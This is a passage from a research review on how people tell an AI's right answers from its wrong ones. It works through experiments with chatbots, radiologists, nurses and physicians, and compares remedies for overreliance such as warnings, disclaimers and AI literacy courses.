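The explanations of overreliance also lead to different predictions about discernment. If people accept answers without thinking, or skip checks to save effort, they may be able to tell wrong answers from right ones but rarely try, and they should do better once they have a reason to look closely. If the AI's way of answering misleads them, looking closely should help much less, because a wrong answer reads like a right one.

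### Discernment in conversations with chatbots

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed data that Chang and colleagues had collected from 667 people. The participants answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, people answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16.

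Higher accuracy alone doesn't prove discernment, since anyone who follows a better AI at random will also improve. To separate the two, Riedl and Weidmann used the 343 participants who gave an answer of their own before opening the chat. In 1,395 cases, either the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, or the reverse. They then added two shares:

sum = share of their own right answers that people kept + share of the AI's right answers that people adopted

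Someone who ignores which side is right gets a sum of 1. For example, a person who follows the AI in a random 70% of disagreements adopts 70% of its right answers and keeps 30% of their own right answers. Perfect discernment gives a sum of 2, and the participants' sum was 1.47.

The two shares are what Schemmer and colleagues call relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, so other results can be compared on the same scale. The hypothetical person paired with the first AI scores 1.15 (0.40 + 0.75). People in the hotel-review experiment score 1.02 (0.72 + 0.30), which means they had almost no discernment. Alone, they did barely better than guessing, so they had little basis for judging the AI's answers.

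The figure of 1.47 may overstate how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, because Riedl and Weidmann did not code what the AI wrote in each chat. They counted the AI's answer as right if the model usually answered that question correctly in separate tests. When a model that usually fails a question happened to get it right in the chat, a person could keep the right answer without any discernment. After allowing for this, they still find that people did better than random mixing by 0.44 with GPT-4o and 0.46 with Llama.

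The same problem affects the paper's most surprising result, that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. Their odds of answering those questions correctly roughly doubled, which would raise a 40% chance of a right answer to about 60%. But "could not solve" means the model was right no more than half the time, so some of the chats probably contained the right answer.

### Gains where the AI is right, losses where it is wrong

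Riedl and Weidmann contrast these conversations with Bansal and colleagues' experiment on reviews and law school questions, in which an AI showed a fixed answer and its confidence, and people could not ask it questions. They compared 1,338 people who saw the AI's answers with 283 who worked alone.

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Law school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
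| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| People with AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Change where the AI was right (points) | +6.3 | +11.3 | +24.7 |
| Change where the AI was wrong (points) | −10.9 | −13.2 | −14.2 |
| Best possible combination | 96.9% | 97.8% | 85.5% |
| Share of the available gain achieved | 38% | 36% | 21% |

The last row compares how much people gained over the better of the two with how much they could have gained. On book reviews, people with the AI scored 3.5 points higher than people alone, while the best possible combination would have scored 9.2 points higher. People who saw the AI's answer did worse than people working alone on all 23 questions the AI got wrong across the three tasks.

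Riedl and Weidmann conclude that people gained almost entirely by deferring to the AI when it was right, unlike the people who could talk to a chatbot, but the contrast is probably smaller than they suggest. Losses on all 23 questions show that people couldn't always tell wrong answers from right ones, but anyone who sometimes accepts wrong advice will lose on the questions where it is wrong.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of the same sum. On the law school questions that the AI got right, people alone were wrong 42% of the time, and the AI cut that by 24.7 points, removing 59% of their errors. On the questions it got wrong, people alone were right 59% of the time, and the AI lowered that by 14.2 points, so they kept 76% of their right answers. The two shares add up to 1.35. The same calculation gives about 1.44 and 1.43 for the two kinds of review. These sums are not far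 from the 1.47 in the conversations. People could see the AI's confidence, which may explain much of their ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

People also differed in how readily they deferred to the AI, and on beer reviews and law school questions this varied almost as much as the quality of their judgement. This makes a person's score with one AI a poor guide to their score with another. For example, one reviewer might be right on 95% of the cases an AI gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, while a more sceptical colleague is right on 88% and 77%.

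| Accuracy of the AI | Deferential reviewer | Sceptical reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 76% | 84% |
| 84% | 86% | 86% |
| 98% | 94% | 88% |

Sceptics will therefore do better in an experiment where the AI is wrong half the time, but they may be worse than more trusting people at reviewing an AI that is nearly always right.

### From twenty questions to a whole task

The experiment by Bansal and colleagues had many participants but only 20 law school questions, seven of which the AI got wrong. Adding participants would show more precisely how people do on those 20 questions, but not how they would do on the rest of the exam. If two of the seven mistakes were unusually easy to spot, everyone's discernment would look better than it is.

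Riedl and Weidmann therefore treat the questions as a sample and estimate how people with the AI would do on new ones, assuming the AI is wrong equally often. Their estimated advantage over people alone or the AI alone, whichever is better, is 3.6 points for book reviews (plausible range 1.0 to 6.6) and 4.8 for beer reviews (1.0 to 7.2). For law school questions it is 4.2, but the range runs from −2.1 to 9.9, so the complementarity on those 20 questions may not extend to new ones. In all three tasks, people with the AI are still estimated to do worse than people alone on questions the AI gets wrong.

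This objection applies to more than one experiment. The hotel study had eight wrong AI verdicts, and the study of hedged medical answers had four. Results from so few mistakes reflect those particular mistakes more than people's general ability to tell wrong answers from right ones.

### How much discernment is enough

Even if people can partly tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones, having them review its answers may not be worthwhile, because review improves accuracy only if they overrule the AI rightly more often than wrongly. On the law school questions, the rates above imply that people overruled it rightly on about 16 questions in 100 and wrongly on about 11, so reviewing helped.

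Suppose a newer AI gets 90% of such questions right, while people alone still get 58% and the errors are independent. If people kept and rejected answers at the same rates as before, they would overrule the AI wrongly more than three times as often as rightly, and would get about 79% right. They would probably defer more to a better AI, reducing the loss. But to improve on its accuracy, they would have to overrule it much more selectively, so discernment that justified a human reviewer for the older AI might not justify one for the newer AI.

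### Professionals given wrong advice

Professionals know more than crowd workers about the cases they judge, but they also start with more right answers that an AI's mistakes could lead them to change. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods describe their experiment, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about the patient. Depending on the case, they had no AI, an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both.

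When the AI's estimates were most accurate, participants separated emergencies from other patients 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When the estimates were most misleading, they did so 96% to 120% worse. A 100% drop would mean that they rated both groups the same on average, and a larger drop would mean that they were more worried about the patients who weren't emergencies.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that misleading AI estimates led participants to misjudge some cases they handled easily alone. A human reviewer should have been most useful in these cases, because the AI struggled with them. The notes did little to prevent the errors, even when the highlighted data didn't support the estimate. However, the figures describe the extremes of the AI's performance, not an average shift, and most participants were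 undergraduates.

Doctors trained to use AI were also vulnerable to its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and critically evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

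| | Original advice | Errors in half of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The drop is an average over all six cases, so it was probably about twice as large on the three with errors. If the errors had no effect on the other cases, physicians still put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with errors, so they evidently did not accept everything they read. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether 62% is worse than these physicians would have done alone. Some of the drop may come from the loss of good advice.

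### Planted and natural errors

A planted error can be easier to notice than a real one if it clashes with the facts of the case, or harder if an expert designed it to be plausible. Researchers also choose which cases contain planted errors, whereas AI systems often fail on cases that people find difficult too. Two recent experiments with doctors kept the AI's own errors.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists were asked to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's reply in one of three formats. The table shows how often radiologists gave GPT-4's main diagnosis. It gives ranges because GPT-4's explanation was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

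| GPT-4's reply | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

When GPT-4 gave a single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning, radiologists followed its right answers about three times as often as its wrong ones. Some of them would have reached the same diagnosis anyway, especially on easy cases where GPT-4 was right, so this ratio may overstate how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

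Spitzer and colleagues say GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists see where it went wrong. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. However, GPT-4 was wrong on four cases when it gave its reasoning, five when it gave only a diagnosis, and seven when it gave a list, so the groups did not face the same errors. When the researchers kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than every group of radiologists, so any ability they had to spot its errors was not enough to improve on its answers.

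*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) can distinguish doctors following the AI into a mistake from doctors making the same mistake independently. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were difficult to diagnose. An assistant built on GPT-4o suggested diagnoses during every consultation, but doctors saw them in only 140, chosen at random.

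| Doctors gave the AI's diagnosis | AI's suggestions hidden | AI's suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 64% | 82% |
| AI wrong | 40% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion agreed with it 57% of the time. When the suggestion was hidden, doctors made the same mistake 40% of the time. An experiment without this comparison would have counted the full 57% as overreliance. The difference of about 17 points between the two rates could be due to chance, because the AI was wrong in only about 50 consultations in each group.

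The AI raised agreement with its answers by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. When it was right, though, there was less room for a rise because more doctors would have agreed with it anyway. Among doctors who would otherwise have given a different answer, about half agreed with the AI when it was right, compared with just over a quarter when it was wrong. If that pattern is real, these doctors had some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but less than the people answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

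### Expertise

The clearest evidence that expertise helps comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

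| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists resisted them much better than the others, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases the AI reads correctly would not find out who was most at risk of following its wrong suggestions.

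Morey, Rayo and Woods report that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would recover from the AI's mistakes. Only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed nurses, however, so an effect of long experience would have been hard to detect.

In the chatbot data, Riedl and Weidmann divided people into three groups by how well they did alone. With GPT-4o, each group got wrong about 15% of the questions they would have got right alone. The most skilled people had more right answers to lose, so they lost 9.5% of all their answers this way, compared with 6.2% for the least skilled. These figures are simulations from a statistical model. Most participants answered only three questions alone, which is too few to sort them reliably by skill, so the analysis may have missed real differences between the groups.

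The results are consistent with each other if expertise helps mainly when it lets someone see the error in the specific case. An experienced radiologist can look at a mammogram and see that the suggested rating is wrong. General skill at mathematics, or a course on the limits of chatbots, is less helpful for recognizing that a particular answer is wrong.

Riedl and Weidmann also find that people did better with AI if their messages showed more awareness of what the chatbot knew and needed to be told. The same people did not do reliably better alone. But this skill may have helped them get better answers from the chatbot rather than reject its bad ones.

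### Answering first and knowing the AI's confidence

People who answer before seeing the AI's answer have something to compare it with, so answering first might help them tell its wrong answers from its right ones, but the evidence is thin. Riedl and Weidmann could calculate their sum only for people who answered first, so they had no comparison group. In the rearrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people who answered first were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Answering first may also make people benefit less from advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors much less once the doctors had formed a hypothesis.

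The AI's confidence is a more promising way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, provided that it is higher for the right ones. Li and Steyvers prove in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* that this difference in confidence can matter more than accuracy. In their model, a person and an AI each give an answer to an ideal decision-maker, who picks the answer more likely to be right.

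Suppose the person is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. One AI is right 80% of the time, but given one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers, it is more confident in the right one only 60% of the time. Li and Steyvers' formula gives a joint accuracy of about 81% for the person and this AI. Another AI is right only 75% of the time, but it is more confident in the right answer in 90% of such pairs. With that AI, the joint accuracy is about 87%.

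Li and Steyvers tested the formula on labels that people and image-recognition programs gave to noisy photographs, and its predictions correlated at 0.92 with the actual results. But a program combined the labels, so the test shows how useful informative confidence could be, not whether people would use it well.

One trial suggests that doctors can use a signal of how accurate each AI answer is likely to be. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's accuracy, based on the judgments of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher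 than the rest. Because they saw both aids, the general accuracy figure may have contributed to the gain. Planted errors may also be easier for the other models to flag than mistakes they would make themselves.

### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would draw its cases from real use and keep the AI's own mistakes, at roughly the rate they occur. The rate matters because people soon become suspicious if the AI is wrong in half the cases, but may stop checking if it is wrong in only one of fifty. The experiment would also need a group working without AI and enough different errors to support a conclusion about the task.

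Testing this takes many cases and participants. If an AI is wrong on 2% of cases, researchers need about 5,000 cases to find 100 different errors. With 100 cases per person, 50 people would have to work with the AI, each meeting about two errors, and another 50 would have to judge the same cases alone. Researchers could save effort by adding extra natural errors, as long as they checked whether the higher error rate made people more careful. If they select only questions that the AI gets wrong, as Marcoccia and colleagues did with film details, they can't test whether people distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

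The experiment would also have to use current models and be repeated as they improve. Most of the evidence on natural errors comes from GPT-4, GPT-4o and older systems. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, and people have to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones to improve on the model's answers. In the chatbot data, people were no more likely to be misled by one of GPT-4o's errors than by one of Llama's, which counts against the worry that a better AI makes people less careful. But most participants answered only nine questions with their chatbot, too few to learn how far they could trust it.

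## Whether the interventions improve judgement or only reduce use of the AI

A good intervention against overreliance helps people reject more of an AI's wrong answers without making them reject as many more of its right ones. Making people doubt all of the AI's answers also reduces overreliance, but they then reject more of the right ones too.

Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions with an AI's help, and a warning makes them more careful. Because each question has only two possible answers, people who reject the AI's answer are right exactly when the AI is wrong.

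| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80% | 60% |
| Difference | 15 points | 30 points |
| Final accuracy if the AI is right 70% of the time | 72.5% | 75% |
| Final accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time | 87.5% | 85% |

The warning improves people's judgement, because it doubles the difference between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. With the weaker AI, it also improves their accuracy. With the better AI, it reduces overreliance just as much but lowers accuracy, because the AI is right nine times out of ten and people also doubt its right answers. The warning improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 20% of the time.

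If the warning had instead lowered both acceptance rates by 20 points, the difference between them would still be 15 points, which would mean people were only using the AI less.

### Three remedies compared

Bo, Wan and Anderson compared three remedies for language models in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They recruited 400 people, who each answered two law school admission questions and estimated how many beans were in two glass jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw ordinary advice, and the others saw one of three altered versions:

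- *Disclaimer* added a sentence reminding people to verify the information.
- *Highlighting* coloured the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- *Withheld answer* gave the argument or calculation but not the conclusion, so people had to work it out.

On the law school questions, half of the advice was wrong. The table covers cases where people's first answers differed from the advice.

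| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Withheld answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting seems mainly to have reduced use of the advice, since people switched less often whether the advice was right or wrong. The disclaimer looks best because it was the only remedy that reliably improved the ratio of right to wrong switches. But the researchers compared that ratio 12 times across the two tasks, so one result of this strength could easily be due to chance. Each group also answered only two law school questions, and none of the remedies measurably changed final accuracy.

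The disclaimer did not reliably help with the jars. When the answer was withheld, the share of people who moved towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. These drops are similar (24 and 28 percentage points), so withholding the answer mostly reduced use of the AI.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the law school questions, it rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they had done so correctly. Asking users whether an intervention helped them would therefore be a weak test of it.

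### Warnings

Warnings take almost no effort to add, and they can work when people can see the AI's mistakes for themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people classify imaginary tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and mislabelled the 10 that had one particular 60:40 mix of colours. The table compares these with the equally difficult samples that had the opposite mix, which the AI labelled correctly. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

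| Information about the AI | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: none | 29% | 5% |
| First experiment: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| First experiment: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Second experiment: no warning | 30% | 6% |
| Second experiment: general warning | 17% | 6% |

The general warning cut errors where the AI was wrong and did no visible harm where it was right. A good remedy should do both, but the task was unusually favourable. People could judge the answer by sight, so doubting the AI usually led them to the right answer. A warning helps someone less if they cannot judge a legal argument or a diagnosis themselves.

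Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy. Their evidence is weak, because the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could be due to chance. In a third experiment, the warning gave some protection, but people with the AI still made more errors than people without it.

Warnings can't achieve much if people already distrust the AI. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases, then showed them advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, that always disagreed with their diagnosis. The students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without a warning and 15.9% of the time with one. The result is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The researchers also designed each case to fit both diagnoses, so the trial can't show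 whether the warning helped students reject wrong advice.

Encouraging scepticism may even make people's decisions worse. TRR 318, a German research centre, describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with an AI whose advice deteriorated over time. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

### Help that depends on the case

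The accuracy ratings in the trial by Qazi and colleagues showed physicians which of ChatGPT's recommendations to doubt, which a general warning would not do. Physicians who saw the ratings scored higher, but half of the recommendations contained planted errors, so being more suspicious of all the advice could also have raised their scores. The trial would be more informative if it reported scores separately for sound and faulty recommendations.

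Another option is to show advice only when the AI disagrees with the person. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this on people comparing photographs of faces. Those who received advice only on disagreements kept 84% of their right answers when the AI was wrong and gave up 59% of their wrong answers when it was right. These shares add up to 1.43, where 1 means no discernment, so they were fairly good at choosing between the two answers. They followed the AI less than the other advice group did, but their overall performance was not reliably different.

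### Why counting successes says little

Of the studies tallied in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, seven found a benefit, five found harm and six found no clear effect. This doesn't mean that remedies help about as often as they do harm.

Some of the "interventions" in the negative group, such as difficult tasks and poor first impressions of the AI, are not things anyone would introduce to improve reliance. The count also doesn't account for the size of each study or of the benefit it found. A study too small to detect a real benefit counts as finding no effect.

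The tally also depends on how each experiment defines success. Cognitive forcing is counted as positive, although it did not improve overall accuracy in the meal experiment. To find out which intervention works best, researchers would need to test several on the same task and report results separately for right and wrong AI advice.

### Teaching people where the AI fails

If people overrely on an AI because they misjudge its abilities, teaching them where it fails should help. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues used a program to find types of question that GPT-3.5 often got wrong, then taught people to recognise them. The teaching did not make people more accurate at answering questions with GPT-3.5.

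Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. They argue that a type of question is worth teaching if it accounts for many of the AI's errors and the AI often fails on it:

coverage = errors of this type ÷ all of the AI's errors

error ratio = errors of this type ÷ right answers of this type

For example, suppose an AI makes 100 errors in total, and gets 30 questions about percentages wrong and 60 right. Percentages then have a coverage of 30% and an error ratio of 0.5, so the AI gets a third of these questions wrong.

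In a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers found five types for which GPT-3.5 had an error ratio of at least 0.5. These types covered 37.6% of its errors. The researchers then tested how well several methods could find such types automatically. The method that Mozannar and colleagues had used described them only moderately well, so the 2023 lessons may have failed partly because they were inaccurate.

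Stringham and colleagues then repeated the 2023 lessons with 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Before and after the lessons, participants said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. Afterwards, 18 of the 20 participants were better at predicting when it would fail.

But the lessons also misled people. Their predictions improved for ten subjects but got worse for four. On questions about machine learning, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%, apparently because people applied the descriptions to questions where they did not fit. The study had no control group and used the same questions before and after the lessons, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

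Better predictions of when an AI will fail don't always lead to better answers, because someone may know that the AI is likely to fail on a question but be unable to answer it alone. Stringham and colleagues therefore argue that the accuracy of people's answers is a poor measure of whether they have learned where the AI fails. That is reasonable for judging a lesson, but an employer also needs to know whether people's work improves.

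Lessons about one model may not apply to the next. On the same mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five types of question with an error ratio of at least 0.5, and GPT-4o had one. Someone who had learned the five types would have had to unlearn at least four of them. GPT-4o's one type covered 11.2% of its errors, so teaching users about it would not have prepared them for most of the errors. As models improve, there may be even less about their errors that can be taught.

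Practice with feedback has a similar limitation. In an experiment described earlier, it made people's confidence more accurate without measurably reducing overreliance.

### AI literacy courses

AI literacy courses teach how AI systems work and why they make mistakes, rather than where a particular model fails, so in principle the lessons should last longer. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short text about ChatGPT on secondary school students, who solved mathematics puzzles with recommendations that were wrong half the time. The students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. According to a University of Warwick summary, those who had read the text did not rely significantly less on wrong advice, but they ignored more of the right advice.

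A longer lesson with practical exercises had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), middle school pupils attended a two-hour workshop before using a chatbot for science tasks. AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI* reports that 76 pupils attended and 40 did not. Those who attended asked follow-up questions more often (59% compared with 28%) and were better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. The study shows only a short-term effect.

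The workshop may have worked better because pupils learned what to do, such as adding context and asking follow-up questions. But the two studies differed in the pupils' ages, the tasks and how the researchers measured success, so they can't show that practice made the difference.

Education can also make people more selective about what they ask. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested a short animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Among 592 Australian adults without a university education, both reduced intentions to ask riskier questions but not safer ones. This is better than general distrust, although the trial measured intentions rather than behaviour.

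Evidence that AI literacy carries over to new situations is weak. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees on a robotics programme improved on quizzes about their course but not on broader tests of AI literacy. The groups were small, so the tests may have missed a modest gain. As described earlier, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when recommendations contained errors. That trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

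Knowing more about AI may also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people with higher AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than others did. The finding doesn't show that courses cause overconfidence, because people who already feel confident may be more likely to learn about AI.

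### Whether the benefits last

People may stop noticing a warning once they have seen it hundreds of times, especially if the AI is usually right. Hospital staff have the same problem with alarms that sound too often. Bo, Wan and Anderson raise this concern about their own disclaimer, which participants saw on only four answers. They suggest showing warnings only when errors are likely, or varying them.

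No trials appear to have followed people for weeks as they got used to an AI warning. The closest evidence comes from Vicente and Matute, whose participants worked for only about 14 minutes. In their first experiment, people who had no information about the AI's accuracy followed more of its mistakes as the session went on, while those told it was wrong 20% of the time remained cautious. In the second, even after the AI was gone, people who had seen the warning repeated the AI's mistake on about 14% of the relevant samples, compared with about 28% for those who had not.

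A longer study suggests that help from an AI does not necessarily teach people to judge for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people who judged news items in three sessions over four weeks. Talking to a chatbot helped them recognise false items at the time, but they did not become better at judging new items alone. The errors studied were in the news rather than in the AI's answers, so this is only indirect evidence about overreliance.

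Experience at work can change people's behaviour much more than a single session does. The radiologists described earlier rejected far fewer of their AI's findings by the second year than at first. An intervention that suits wary new users may therefore be wrong for the same people a year later.

Underreliance also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for quizzes, students ignored correct advice and then answered wrongly in 14.6% of attempts, more often than they followed wrong advice. A warning about overreliance could easily have made their results worse. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* cautions that many remedies can backfire and recommends testing them with users.

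### What the remedies cost

Remedies can take more time than they are worth. In the jar task, people spent nearly twice as long on advice with the answer withheld, relative to the time they had taken to answer alone. In the invented example with the weaker AI, the warning produced 2.5 more right answers per 100 questions. If it also made people spend 15 seconds longer on each question, the 100 questions would take 25 minutes longer, or 10 minutes for each extra right answer. That would be worthwhile for a diagnosis but too long for a film recommendation.

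Users may also dislike a remedy enough to avoid it. People in the comparison by Bo, Wan and Anderson rated highlighted advice as less helpful and less accurate than ordinary advice. They had to use the version they were given, so the experiment can't show how many would have switched the highlighting off. At work, some people might move to another chatbot.

Interruptions may be a particular problem for writing. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested remedies on decisions with right and wrong answers, whereas people who write with AI want to work without interruption. They may not tolerate a pause after every sentence of an email, even if a pause before a diagnosis is acceptable.

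The table matches the main remedies to the causes they address.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Best evidence | Known cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons on where the AI fails | People misjudge its abilities | Stringham and colleagues: better predictions of failure | Lessons can mislead and go out of date |
| AI literacy courses | People misunderstand how AI works | *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*: better judgement of answers | Short texts may only increase distrust |
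| General warnings | People expect too few errors | Vicente and Matute: fewer wrong answers accepted on an easy task | May fade with repetition |
| Comparing person and AI on each case | People don't know who is more likely to be right | Ma and colleagues: higher accuracy with adaptive workflow | Needs many answers from each user |
| Cognitive forcing | People accept answers without thinking | Buçinca and colleagues: fewer wrong answers accepted | Can lose right answers and add effort |
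| Explanations that are easy to check | Checking takes too much effort | Vasconcelos and colleagues: less overreliance in hard mazes | Few real tasks allow them |
| Payment for accuracy | Checking isn't worth the effort | Marcoccia and colleagues: more willingness to admit ignorance | Costs money and leaves most of the problem |
| Hedged wording | Answers sound too certain | Kim, Liao and colleagues: fewer wrong answers accepted | Can drive people away from right answers |
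| Accuracy rating for each answer | People can't tell which answers to doubt | Qazi and colleagues: higher diagnostic scores | Needs other models that can spot the errors |
| Dividing cases between people and AI | People make a better AI's answers worse | Agarwal and colleagues: higher accuracy than joint review | Nobody corrects the AI's errors, and skills may fade |
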